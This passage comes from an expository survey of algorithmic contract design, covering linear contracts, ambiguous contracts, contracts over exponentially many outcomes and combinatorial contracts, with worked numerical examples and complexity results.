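| Action 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 89.1/90 = 0.99 | 0.01 · 100 = 1 |

Rewards and costs grow tenfold or more from one action to the next, but welfare grows by only 0.9. To get the agent to switch to the next action, the principal must give up nearly all of the additional reward, and she keeps 1 every time. In their 2026 introduction, Dütting and colleagues call this the equal-revenue setting. As ε shrinks, the highest welfare, n − ε(n − 1), approaches n, while the best linear contract still earns her 1.

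The outcome distributions, which the table omits, determine whether another contract can earn the full welfare of 2.8. If the project earns either 100 or nothing, the three actions succeed with probabilities 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Linear contracts are optimal for such projects, so no contract earns more than 1 and the ratio is 1.

To capture the full 2.8, the principal has to pay exactly 97.2 on average for action 3, and the agent must gain nothing by choosing action 1 or 2 instead. Action 1 is free, so she cannot pay for any outcome it might produce. The agent's expected payment under action 2 can be at most its cost of 8.1, which is a twelfth of 97.2. Some outcome must therefore be impossible under action 1 and at least twelve times as likely under action 3 as under action 2. One such outcome is enough, because she can pay only when it occurs.

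In the simplest case, each action always leads to its own reward of 1, 10 or 100, and the principal pays 97.2 for a reward of 100 and nothing otherwise. She can do about as well with a much weaker signal. Suppose the project that earns 100 or nothing instead earns 101 with probability 0.001 under action 3. The principal can pay 97,200 for a reward of 101 and nothing for 100. She again keeps about 2.8, while linear contracts still earn her about 1. This version has only three outcomes for any number of actions, so having few outcomes does not bound the ratio. Neither does the usual regularity condition, the monotone likelihood ratio property, which both versions satisfy.

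### Ranges of rewards and costs

A bound of n is of little use if the agent can vary his effort in a thousand small steps. Dütting and colleagues therefore proved two bounds that do not depend on n. One of them applies when all expected rewards lie between 1 and H, and it limits the ratio to at most 2⌈log₂ H⌉. With expected rewards between 1 and 16, for example, the bound is 8 even if there are a thousand actions. The proof groups the actions on the envelope by expected reward, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on, and then repeats the earlier argument with one step per group instead of one per action. The factor of 2 in the bound arises because expected rewards within a group differ by less than a factor of two.

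Sorting by cost similarly gives a bound of 4⌈log₂ C⌉ for costs between 1 and C. With ε = 1/2, the equal-revenue instance has rewards 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its highest welfare is (n + 1)/2, linear contracts earn at most 1, and n is about log₂ H. Both bounds are therefore tight up to a constant factor, and the worst-case ratios are Θ(log H) and Θ(log C). So a linear contract can be far from optimal only if the agent has many actions and both the rewards and the costs vary enormously.

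In the worst case, the principal cannot gain much by switching to another monotone contract, one under which pay never falls as the reward rises, such as a bonus or debt contract. Dütting and colleagues constructed instances in which the optimal contract earns nearly n − 1 times as much as the best monotone one.

For n = 4, their construction starts with the three actions above and rewards of 0, 100 and slightly more than 100, where only action 3 ever produces the last of these, and rarely. It adds a fourth action that costs 100 and always produces a slightly higher reward still. The optimal contract makes one huge payment for the rare reward and leaves the principal with 2.8. A monotone contract would have to pay the agent at least as much for the highest reward, and he would take the fourth action to collect it. To prevent this, the principal can pay only about 2.8 more for the rare reward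 than for 100. Because the reward is so rare, this adds little to the agent's expected pay, and the principal again earns only about 1.

### What a ratio of n justifies

The bound is a weak guarantee for the principal. With twenty actions, it guarantees her 5% of what she could have earned, and no employer would choose a commission for that reason. Dütting and colleagues nevertheless call their bounds surprisingly positive. It had been unclear whether any single feature of the problem would limit the loss. They showed that a small number of actions, a narrow range of rewards or a narrow range of costs is enough by itself, and they argue that few popular versions of the model lack all three.

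The bad instance also overstates the optimal contract's advantage. Under a share of 0.99, the principal pays 99 for work she could have got for 97.2. She overpays by less than 2%, and the ratio is 2.8 only because her margin is so thin that the overpayment cuts her profit from 2.8 to 1. In the three-outcome version, the contract that beats the commission relies on one huge, rare payment and is fragile, as such contracts usually are, so its advantage in theory is little evidence that it would do better in practice.

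But the case for linear contracts is weaker in the version where each action has its own reward. The optimal contract there is a bonus of 97.2 for reaching 100, which is monotone and no harder to explain than a commission. The approximation results therefore do not favour linear contracts over other simple ones. The two robustness theorems do, since they compare the linear contract with every alternative, and they better explain why commissions are common. Later work on private types studied whether uncertainty about the agent's type also favours linear contracts.

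The method came from work on auctions, but the guarantees are much weaker for contracts. Under the usual regularity condition on bidders' values, an auction with reserve prices is within a factor of two of the optimum. Under the comparable condition for contracts, the ratio is still n.

The parallel fails because a posted price is optimal for selling to a single buyer, while a linear contract may not be optimal for hiring a single agent. Suppose the buyer's value is at least p with probability 1/p, for every price p from 1 to H. Every such price earns the seller 1 on average, just as every critical share earns the principal 1, while the buyer's average value grows with log H. By Myerson's theorem, though, no auction earns more than 1 here. The seller's only evidence of the buyer's value is his own behaviour, whereas the principal sees an outcome that is evidence of the agent's action. Payment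 under a linear contract depends only on that outcome's value to her, not on anything else it reveals about the action.

### Contracts that leave the payment rule unclear

Many contracts are vague. A builder must use "superior materials", and a university promotes people for "research productivity and excellence". In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a principal can profit from being deliberately vague. In their model, she announces a set of possible payment rules without revealing which one will apply. The agent is pessimistic and judges each action by the rule that would pay him least for it. Every rule must cost the principal the same if he takes the action she wants, since otherwise he could guess that she would use the cheapest.

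Suppose a project can fail or succeed in two ways, A and B, which are both worth 2 to the principal.

| | Failure | Success A | Success B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Action 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The best ordinary contract pays 1 for either success. The agent takes action 4, and the principal keeps 2 − 1 = 1. Now suppose she announces that she will pay 1.5 for one kind of success and nothing for the other, without saying which. Action 4 gives the agent an expected payment of 0.75 under either rule, which covers his cost. Action 2 pays him nothing if only success B counts, and action 3 pays him nothing if only success A counts. Because he fears the worst case, he considers both worthless and takes action 4, and the principal keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25.

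Dütting and colleagues proved that an optimal ambiguous contract never needs more than n − 1 rules, each paying for a single outcome. Under the monotone likelihood ratio property, two rules are enough. One pays for the best outcome the desired action can produce, which deters cheaper actions. The other pays for the worst, which deters costlier ones. An algorithm finds the optimum in about n²m steps. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) extends the model to principals who may use at most k rules.

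Ambiguity also lets the principal induce more actions. An action is now ruled out only if another single action has the same outcome probabilities at a lower cost, whereas without ambiguity a lower-cost mixture of actions is enough to rule it out. The agent can gain too: in one example, his utility rises from 0 to 0.2 while the principal's rises from 3 to 4.

If rewards are never negative, ambiguity can multiply the principal's utility by at most n − 1, and some instances come arbitrarily close to that factor. The upper bound comes from linear contracts. By the earlier argument, an ordinary contract that pays the agent a share of the reward above the lowest one earns the principal at least 1/(n − 1) of the highest welfare, and no ambiguous contract can earn more than the highest welfare. If rewards can be negative, the gain has no limit.

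This trick does not work with linear contracts. Suppose the principal promises "20% or 30%". The lower share pays less for every positive reward, so it is the worst rule for every action, and the agent behaves as if she had offered 20%. In the example above, the trick works because different actions have different worst rules. Dütting and colleagues proved that a class of contracts is immune to the trick if and only if, of any two contracts in the class, one pays at least as much as the other for every reward. Linear contracts meet this condition when rewards are not negative. Contracts that combine a share with a fixed sum do not, because 10% plus 1 pays more than 30% for rewards below 5 and less for rewards above 5. The class of all monotone contracts also fails the condition.

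This gives agents a reason to insist on a plain commission, whereas Carroll's theorem gives principals a reason to use one. The agents' reason applies only if they are pessimistic and do not randomize. In the example, an agent who tosses a coin between actions 2 and 3 produces each kind of success with probability 1/4. He expects 0.375 under either rule and his cost is 0.25, so his net gain is 0.125, compared with zero from action 4. To get him to choose action 4, the principal would have to raise the payment from 1.5 to 2, and she would then keep 1, the same as without ambiguity. Dütting and colleagues proved that ambiguity never helps the principal against an agent who can randomize.

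## Contracts with exponentially many outcomes, 2020

Linear programs are impractical for finding an optimal contract when there are too many outcomes to list. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, presented at a conference in January 2020, Dütting and colleagues studied what a principal can compute when a short description specifies exponentially many outcomes.

### Eight outcomes from three items

In the model, an agent tries to sell m items for the principal. Each action sells each item with a certain probability, independently of the others, and the outcome is the set of items sold. The principal's reward is the total profit from those items. With 50 items and three actions, 203 numbers describe the problem: 150 probabilities, 50 profits and three costs. But the linear program has a separate payment variable for each of the 2⁵⁰ outcomes, about 10¹⁵ in all.

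The following example, modelled on one of their proofs, has three items and therefore only eight outcomes. Item A earns the principal a profit of 12, and she sells the accessories B and C at cost.

| | Sells A | Sells B | Sells C | Cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/7 | 0 | 4 |
| Action 2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 6/7 | 0 | 8 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 12 |

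The principal could pay 3 for each sale of A. The agent would then choose action 3, and she would keep 9. But sales of B and C are also evidence of which action he took, although they earn her nothing. Action 3 can lead to four outcomes. For each one, the last column shows what the principal would pay on average if she induced action 3 by paying for that outcome alone.

| Items sold | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Expected payment |
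|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 18/84 | 2/84 | 21/84 | 7 |
| A and B | 6/84 | 6/84 | 21/84 | 1.4 |
| A and C | 3/84 | 12/84 | 21/84 | 2.33 |
| All three | 1/84 | 36/84 | 21/84 | Impossible |

The optimal contract pays 5.6 if the agent sells A and B but not C, and nothing otherwise. This leaves the principal 10.6. No contract is cheaper, because an even mixture of actions 1 and 2 produces each of these outcomes with probability at least 6/84, so under any contract it earns the agent at least 2/7 of what action 3 does.

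### Searching for the outcome to pay for

As in the basic model, some optimal contract pays for at most n − 1 outcomes, so the contract is short. The hard part is finding those outcomes. Dütting and colleagues use the dual program, which has only one weight for each alternative action but one constraint for each outcome.

The ellipsoid method can solve such a program without listing its constraints. It maintains a region that must contain any solution and tests the point at its centre. A subroutine called a separation oracle either confirms that the point satisfies every constraint or returns one that it violates. The violated constraint rules out part of the region, and the method repeats the test on a smaller region. The number of rounds is polynomial, so the method runs in polynomial time if the oracle does.

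Let Λ be the sum of the weights. Dividing the weights by Λ turns them into a mixture of the alternative actions, and the constraint for an outcome S becomes

1 − 1/Λ ≤ (probability of S under the mixture) / (probability of S under the desired action).

The right side is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so the oracle only has to find the outcome with the largest likelihood ratio. In the example, the left side is 1/2 when actions 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1. The right side for the outcome "A and B" is 6/21, so this constraint is violated. It holds only if Λ is at most 1.4, which is also the lowest expected payment.

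With a single alternative action, the search is easy because the algorithm can consider each item separately. The best evidence of action 3 would be a sale of all three items if action 1 were the only alternative, and a sale of A alone if action 2 were the only alternative. When both are available, the principal needs an outcome that is rare under both. Under action 1, the odds against selling the three items are 2, 3 and 6 to 1, and under action 2 these are the odds in favor of selling them. An outcome's probability is proportional to the product of these odds over the unsold items under action 1, and over the sold items under action 2. The two products always multiply to 36, so their sum is smallest when both equal 6, which is possible here because 2 × 3 = 6. Deciding whether a long list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal products is NP-hard. Dütting and colleagues used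 this to prove that finding an optimal contract is NP-hard even with only three actions.

Their algorithm therefore approximates the search. It goes through the items one at a time, decides whether to include each in the outcome, and records how likely every partial outcome is under each action. When two partial outcomes have nearly equal probabilities under every action, it keeps only one of them. The errors compound over the m items, but they stay small enough that the final likelihood ratio is within a factor 1 + δ of the largest.

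The algorithm keeps at most about (2m² log(1/q)/δ)ⁿ partial outcomes, where q is the smallest nonzero probability of selling or not selling an item. This bound is polynomial in m and 1/δ for a fixed number of actions n, so the algorithm is an FPTAS, but it may not be practical. With 50 items, three actions, δ = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the bound is about 10¹⁶, which is more than the number of outcomes. The algorithm has an advantage on larger problems, because doubling the number of items multiplies the bound by only 64.

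### From approximate weights to a contract

An approximate oracle can miss a slight violation, so the ellipsoid method may accept weights that break some constraints and overestimate the lowest payment. Dividing the solution by 1 + δ fixes this in many other problems, but not here, because smaller weights also shrink the side of the constraint that needs to be large. Dütting and colleagues instead start by multiplying the left side of every constraint by 1 + δ. Any weights that the approximate oracle accepts then satisfy the original constraints exactly.

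To recover a contract, the algorithm keeps only the outcomes whose constraints the oracle returned. There are polynomially many, so it can solve a small linear program with payments for those outcomes alone. The resulting contract costs the principal no more than the cheapest exact one. However, the stricter constraints correspond to an agent who overvalues his pay for the desired action by a factor of 1 + δ, so a real agent might do slightly better with another action.

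Dütting and colleagues call an action δ-incentive compatible (δ-IC) if the agent could gain at most δ by switching to another, after scaling the rewards so that no action's expected reward exceeds 1. With δ = 0.1 in the example, the principal would offer 4.91 instead of 5.6 for selling A and B but not C. The agent would expect 0.23 from action 3 and 0.35 from either free action, so he would give up 0.12 by choosing action 3, as the principal wants. For any fixed number of actions, Dütting and colleagues' algorithm finds a δ-IC contract that earns the principal at least as much as the best exactly incentive-compatible contract.

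They give two reasons why an agent might accept such a loss. Economists have evidence that employees "gift" effort to their employers, and an agent may not bother to work out whether a recommended action is his best. A more cautious principal would fear that a nearly indifferent agent might choose the action that is worse for her. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) takes this view and evaluates a contract by the worst action for the principal within δ of the agent's best.

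A principal who does not want to rely on the agent's goodwill can convert a δ-IC contract into an exact one. She pays a fraction 1 − √δ of the original payments and adds a share √δ of the reward, which brings the agent's interests closer to her own. If the original contract earned her U, the new one earns at least (1 − √δ)U − (√δ − δ). With δ = 0.0001 and U = 0.5, she gets at least 0.485. Some loss is unavoidable, because in one family of examples a δ-IC contract earns a third more than any exact contract, however small δ is. But in those examples the principal's profit is only about a fraction δ of the reward.

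### Many actions

The algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of actions, and Dütting and colleagues proved that this is hard to avoid. If the number of actions can grow, finding a contract within any constant factor of the optimum is NP-hard. Even if the agent will give up as much as 1/400 in utility, it is NP-hard to guarantee the principal more than 65% of what the best exact contract earns.

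The proof starts from logical formulas made of clauses such as "x or not y or z". A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Johan Håstad had proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses.

Dütting and colleagues turn each variable into a worthless item, so that each outcome corresponds to an assignment in which a variable is true if its item is sold. Each clause becomes a free action that produces only the outcomes that violate the clause. Under the action for the clause above, x and z never sell, y always sells, and every other item sells with probability 1/2. Under the costly action that the principal wants, every worthless item sells with probability 1/2.

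They then add one valuable item, worth 10 in a typical case. The costly action costs 8.1 and always sells the item, while the free actions sell it with probability 0.1. These are the first two actions of the equal-revenue instance, in which the welfare is 1.9 but the principal earns only 1 if the sale is her only evidence of the agent's action.

- If the formula is satisfiable, no free action can produce the satisfying assignment. The principal pays only if the agent produces that assignment and sells the valuable item, and she keeps the entire 1.9.
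- If every assignment violates nearly 1/8 of the clauses, every outcome for the worthless items is about as likely under an average free action as under the costly one. These items are then almost useless as evidence, and she earns only about 1.

An algorithm that reliably came closer to the optimum than this gap would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula. Longer equal-revenue instances can make the gap as large as any constant.

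The proof relies on enormous payments, so it does not rule out an efficient algorithm for principals who cannot make them. For example, with 50 variables and a single satisfying assignment, the optimal contract for a project worth 10 pays 8.1 × 2⁵⁰, about nine quadrillion, for an outcome that almost never happens.

### Linear contracts and a more obliging agent

A larger δ makes the problem easier. Dütting and colleagues proved that, for every constant δ, some δ-IC linear contract earns the principal a constant fraction of the highest welfare, however many actions and items there are. An algorithm can find the best such contract in polynomial time, because evaluating a linear contract requires only each action's cost and expected reward.

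The proof adapts the argument behind the bound of n for linear contracts, which added up the welfare gained at each critical value. The new version groups these values into bands whose ends differ by a factor of at most 1 + δ, and puts all the values below some threshold γ into one band. An agent who will give up δ takes the most productive action in a band at a slightly lower share than he would otherwise require, so the sum needs only one term per band. The principal is guaranteed a fraction

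(1 − γ) / (⌈log₁₊δ(1/γ)⌉ + 1)

of the highest welfare. With δ = 0.1 and the best choice of γ, this is about 6%, or one sixteenth. The earlier bound guarantees a fraction 1/n without any goodwill, so the new one is an improvement only when the agent has at least sixteen actions.

It can also require the agent to give up a lot. In the three-action equal-revenue instance, with expected rewards of 1, 10 and 100, a share of 0.9 would pay the agent 90 for action 3, which costs him 97.2. Either of the other actions would leave him with 0.9. He therefore gives up 8.1 by choosing action 3, which is 0.081 after scaling, so δ = 0.1 permits it. The principal keeps 10, although the project's welfare is only 2.8. Even if she added a fixed payment of 7.2 so that he broke even, he would still give up 8.1, nearly three times the project's welfare. The theorem is more convincing when welfare is large compared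 with δ.

### Where the parallel with auctions breaks down

This approach came from auctions. In 2012 and 2013, Yang Cai, Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg used separation oracles to compute revenue-maximizing auctions for many items, and they too allowed participants a small gain from deviating. Their method reduces the seller's problem to allocating items to maximize welfare. This is easy if bidders value each item separately, because each item can go to whoever values it most. In a contract problem, however, the oracle searches for evidence, and simple rewards do not make the search easier because it does not involve the rewards.

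Optimal auctions can also be hard to compute. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026) studies items whose values all follow the same distribution. With a single buyer, finding the exact optimum takes polynomial time if the number of possible values per item is fixed, but is #P-hard if that number can grow. Contracts would also be simpler if each action sold every item with the same probability. Only the number of sales would then matter, and the linear program would need m + 1 payments instead of 2ᵐ.

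A second difference is that an algorithm can do well on some auction and persuasion problems using only random samples from the relevant distributions, but Dütting and colleagues showed that this can fail for contracts with just two actions and two items. In their example, effort makes one rarely sold item more likely to sell and the other less likely, and the principal does not know which is which. Until she sees a sale, she cannot tell which item's sale to reward. If the rarest outcome has probability η, getting within a factor of 1.15 of the optimum can take on the order of 1/√η samples. A number of samples polynomial in 1/η is enough, but η shrinks exponentially as items are added.

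### Several outcomes since 2020

A few researchers have continued to study contracts with more than two outcomes. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2023), in *Multi-Agent Contract Design*, gave each member of a team his own observable outcome. Their linear program is also exponentially large, and they solve it with an approximate separation oracle that runs in polynomial time for two classes of problems. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (2022) covers agents with private types. Its program has a variable for each of exponentially many possible contracts, and an efficient oracle solves the search problem.

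Feldman describes two other models. In 2024, Federico Cacciamani and colleagues studied teams with a full list of outcomes and let the principal randomize over the actions she recommends and the accompanying contracts. Randomizing can increase her payoff by an unlimited factor, and an algorithm finds a nearly optimal scheme in polynomial time. In 2025, Sumit Goel and Wade Hann-Caruthers studied a principal who must divide a fixed budget among agents with individual outcomes. The best contracts give each agent a weight and split the budget among the successful agents with the highest weights, in proportion to those weights.

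In most other combinatorial models, a project either succeeds or fails. Linear contracts are then optimal, so the principal needs to choose only one share for each agent. *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts* (2025) proves that linear contracts remain optimal even if she is unsure of the agent's type. It also proves that under linear contracts, any set of outcomes reduces to success and failure. If success is worth R, an action with expected reward Rᵢ is equivalent to one that succeeds with probability Rᵢ/R. Results for two outcomes therefore often extend to many outcomes if the principal uses only linear contracts. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that its own analysis extends in this way.

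With more than two outcomes, using only linear contracts can reduce the principal's profit. In the three-item example, the best linear contract ignores B and C and earns the principal 9 instead of 10.6. Feldman calls the field's "near-exclusive focus on binary outcomes" a key limitation. Two recent papers on teams, *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) and *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2026), still assume binary outcomes.

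Part of the reason is that there is no settled way to model more than two outcomes. With two outcomes, the single number f(S) is enough to describe each set S of actions or agents, but with more, each set needs a probability distribution over outcomes. The principal then has to search for the best evidence as well as the best set.

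## One agent choosing among many combinations of actions, 2021–2026

When a project can only succeed or fail, the principal chooses only one number, the agent's share α. The difficulty is predicting which actions the agent will take for a given share. An agent who can take any combination of n actions has 2ⁿ options, and the textbook method would require solving a linear program for each one.

*Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model that most later work on this problem uses. Action i costs the agent cᵢ, and a set S of actions costs him the sum c(S). The project succeeds with probability f(S). Success is worth 1 to the principal, and she pays the agent α if it occurs, so on average he gets αf(S) − c(S) and she gets (1 − α)f(S). Holmström and Milgrom had studied agents with several tasks in 1991, but their agent can divide his effort among the tasks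 in any proportion, a setup that Dütting and colleagues considered less suitable for computational analysis.

### The agent as a shopper

Dividing the agent's utility by α does not change which set he likes best. He therefore chooses the set that maximizes

f(S) − Σ cᵢ/α,

summed over the actions in S. This is the answer to a demand query in which action i has the price cᵢ/α. A bidder who valued bundles according to f would buy exactly the set of actions that the agent takes. Raising the share works like a sale in which every price falls by the same percentage, and doubling the share halves them all.

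If f is additive, the agent can decide about each action separately. In Feldman's example, three actions add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the probability of success and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent takes each action once his share of what it adds covers its cost, which happens at shares of 1/3, 1/2 and 0.8.

| Share α | Agent's actions | Probability of success | Agent's cost | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
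| 0 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The principal does best by offering a share of 1/2. Action 3 would raise welfare from 0.3 to 0.4, but she doesn't induce it because she would have to pay the higher share on the whole project.

As with single actions, the best share is either zero or a critical value. A critical value equals the extra cost of the agent's new set divided by its extra reward. For the switch from action 1 to actions 1 and 2, this is 0.1/0.2 = 1/2. (Feldman's survey prints the fraction upside down in one place.) An additive f has at most n critical values, but other functions can have as many as 2ⁿ − 1, and whether the principal can find her best share depends largely on this number.

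### Listing the critical values

In 2021, Dütting and colleagues used a special procedure to step from each critical value to the next. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur, 2023) replaced it with a recursive algorithm that works for any rewards and costs and needs only the agent's best responses. Ramiro Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues found such an algorithm at about the same time. Eisner and Severance had published the idea in 1976, in a paper on dividing up records in large databases.

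1. Find the agent's best response at both ends of an interval of shares. If the two sets are the same, the interval contains no critical value.
2. If they differ, compute the share M at which he would be indifferent between the two sets, and find his best response at M.
3. If no other set is better for him at M, then M is the only critical value in the interval. If another set is better, repeat the procedure on the intervals below and above M.

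In the additive example, the agent does nothing at a share of 0 and takes all three actions at a share of 1. He is indifferent between these two choices at M = 0.6/1 = 0.6, but at that share he prefers to take only actions 1 and 2. Below 0.6, the algorithm compares doing nothing with taking actions 1 and 2, which gives M = 0.4, where he prefers action 1 alone. The next comparisons give 1/3 and 1/2, and no other set is better at either share. Above 0.6, the algorithm finds 0.8 in one step. After the first two queries, each query either reveals a new set or confirms a critical value, so finding k critical values takes 2k + 1 queries, or seven here.

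The principal can therefore compute her best share efficiently if f has few critical values and demand queries are fast to answer. *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (Baldwin, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the only known technique for efficient contract design in this model.

### Why gross substitutes have few critical values

For gross substitutes functions, the greedy procedure answers demand queries, so the remaining question is how many critical values there are. There can be more than n, because the agent may drop an action and then resume it as its share of the reward rises. In another of Feldman's examples, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.25 and action 2 with probability 0.5, but together they succeed with probability only 0.55. Action 3 adds 0.25 to any combination's probability. The three actions cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125.

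| Critical value | Agent's actions | Probability of success | Sum of ranks | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.2375 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.4125 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.8 | 6 | 0.4 |

At a share of 0.1, the agent replaces action 1 with the more productive action 2, and at 0.25 he adds action 1 back. The principal does best with a share of 0.1.

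Dütting and colleagues proved that there are at most n(n + 1)/2 critical values. They rank the actions by cost, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest, and add up the ranks of the actions in the agent's set. This sum is a whole number no greater than 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, so the bound follows if the sum rises at every critical value.

To show that it rises, the proof first changes the costs very slightly, which cannot reduce the number of critical values. The greedy procedure then faces at most one tie at each critical value, either between adding an action and stopping or between two actions. Under the gross substitutes condition, breaking the tie the other way doesn't change the rest of the set. So as the share rises past a critical value, the agent either adds one action or replaces one action with another. Because the cost of his set rises with the share, any replacement is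 more expensive than the action it replaces and so has a higher rank.

With 50 actions, the principal has to compare at most 1,275 shares. This bound is tight up to a constant factor, because some gross substitutes functions over n actions have on the order of n² critical values.

### Complements, and mixtures of the two

Some actions make others more productive, as when an agent buys a computer or learns a new technology that he can use for many later tasks. Dütting and colleagues showed that such rewards, called supermodular, are even easier than gross substitutes in one respect, since there are at most n critical values. When the agent's share rises, he gains more from the actions he already takes, and any he adds make those more productive, so he has no reason to drop them. His set of actions can therefore only grow, and it can do so at most n times. A standard algorithm for minimizing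 submodular functions finds his best response. The result still holds if costs are submodular, so that each action becomes cheaper when he takes others with it.

In 2025, Michal Feldman and Liat Yashin extended the method to "ultra" functions. For these functions, greedily adding the best remaining action, even at a loss, finds the best set of every size at any prices, and the agent then takes the best of these sets. For example, every function that depends only on the number of actions is ultra, even if the third action adds much more than the second. The gross substitutes functions are exactly the monotone functions that are both ultra and submodular.

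Baldwin and colleagues found a larger class that contains all of these, called All Substitutes and Complements (ASC). They treat the prices of the n actions as a point in n-dimensional space and divide the space into regions in which a buyer wants the same set. As the share α rises, the point with prices cᵢ/α moves in a straight line towards the point with prices cᵢ, and it crosses a border between regions at each critical value. A function belongs to ASC if crossing a border always means adding several actions, removing several, or exchanging one for one. The sum of ranks then still rises at every critical value, so there are at most n(n + 1)/2 critical values.

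The argument would fail if the agent could exchange one action for two, because replacing the action of rank 4 with those of ranks 1 and 2 can raise his cost while lowering the sum of ranks from 4 to 3. Baldwin and colleagues conjecture that, under mild assumptions, no broader class defined by such borders guarantees a polynomial number of critical values.

A short list of critical values is useful only if there is also a fast way to find the agent's best responses. Baldwin and colleagues start from prices so high that the buyer wants nothing, then change them to the desired prices one at a time. After each change, the best set either stays the same or becomes one of its neighbours across a border. The search is fast if each set has few possible neighbours, as when at most two actions change at once. This condition holds when there are two groups of actions, with substitutes within each group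 and complements across groups. It does not hold for all of ASC, because an agent who may add any number of actions at once has exponentially many possible neighbours to check.

### Where the method breaks down

With diminishing returns alone, the number of critical values can grow exponentially with the number of actions. Dütting and colleagues constructed submodular functions on n actions with 2ⁿ − 1 critical values, one for every nonempty set of actions. Their construction for two actions gives action 1 a reward of 20 and a cost of 1, and action 2 a reward of 200 and a cost of 20, with a joint reward of 202. Dividing all these numbers by 202 turns the rewards into probabilities. The three critical values are 1/20, where the agent starts taking action 1, 19/180, where it switches to action 2, and 1/2, where it starts taking both.

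Each added action is valuable enough to displace all the earlier ones when it first becomes worthwhile. The earlier actions then return at higher shares, through the same sequence of switches. Adding an action therefore doubles the number of critical values and adds one, giving 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Three actions give seven critical values, more than the six that gross substitutes would allow.

An algorithm might find the best share without going through the whole list, so a long list does not prove that the problem is hard. Dütting and colleagues proved NP-hardness separately, using the problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 10. Each number becomes an action, the reward is the sum of the chosen numbers, capped at 10, and each action costs 1/100 of its number.

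At a share of 1/100, the agent breaks even on any set whose total is at most 10. He takes the largest such total, 3 + 6 = 9, and the principal gets 0.99 · 9 = 8.91. At a share of 2/100, he is willing to overshoot the target with 5 + 6 = 11, and she gets 0.98 · 10 = 9.8, which is more. If the numbers were 3, 5 and 7, he could hit the target exactly, and the lower share would earn her 9.9. Anyone who can find the best share can therefore tell whether some of the numbers add up to 10.

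These instances have at most two critical values. They are hard because it is difficult to work out which set of actions the agent will take, and this difficulty can rule out even a rough approximation. In 2024, Tomer Ezra, Michal Feldman and Maya Schlesinger proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm using only value queries can approximate the best contract within any constant factor for submodular rewards. Their proof uses projects for which it is NP-hard to tell whether a small set of actions guarantees success or only much larger sets come close to guaranteeing it.

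For XOS rewards, achieving any ratio better than roughly √n is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network. An algorithm with ratio β for contracts would estimate the size of that group within a factor of β²/4, and achieving a factor much better than n is NP-hard.

### Exact and approximate answers with demand queries

If an oracle answers demand queries, the algorithm can determine what the agent will do at any share. Dütting and colleagues asked in 2021 whether this would make the problem tractable for submodular rewards. Dütting, Feldman, Yoav Gal-Tzur and Aviad Rubinstein showed in a 2026 paper that it would not, because finding the exact optimum can take exponentially many demand queries, whether or not P = NP.

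The construction hides the best contract among exponentially many others that are almost as good. The version with additive rewards and supermodular costs is the easiest to follow. With three actions worth 1, 2 and 4, each of the seven nonempty sets has a different total reward t, from 1 to 7. The costs recreate the equal-revenue setting, in which the agent moves to the set with total t at a share of (t − 1)/t, and the principal earns exactly 1 at each of these shares. Lowering the cost of one secret set by a tiny amount makes it the only optimal set, which the algorithm then has to find. A query at given prices gives information only about the few sets that are nearly optimal at those prices, so the algorithm may need a number of queries exponential in the number of actions.

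A principal who would accept slightly less than the optimum avoids this problem. Let δ = 1 − α be the share she keeps, and suppose she tries δ = 0.9, 0.9², 0.9³, .... One of these values lies below the optimal δ by at most 10%. At that value she pays the agent slightly more than at the optimum, and a higher share never leads him to choose a less rewarding set. She therefore gets at least 90% of the optimum from that share, without knowing where any critical value is.

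The only remaining question is how small a share δ the principal must try, because the optimal δ may be extremely small. Dütting and colleagues observed in 2021 that if every reward and cost is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, the optimal δ is at least 2⁻ᵏ. With k = 50, she needs to try 329 shares. This is quite practical, but the number grows with the precision of the input. By 2025 the same researchers had removed this dependence for additive costs and any monotone reward function, with a scheme that uses on the order of n²/ε queries. Demand queries thus give an FPTAS for submodular rewards, which otherwise have no constant-factor approximation.

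### Approximation with arbitrary costs

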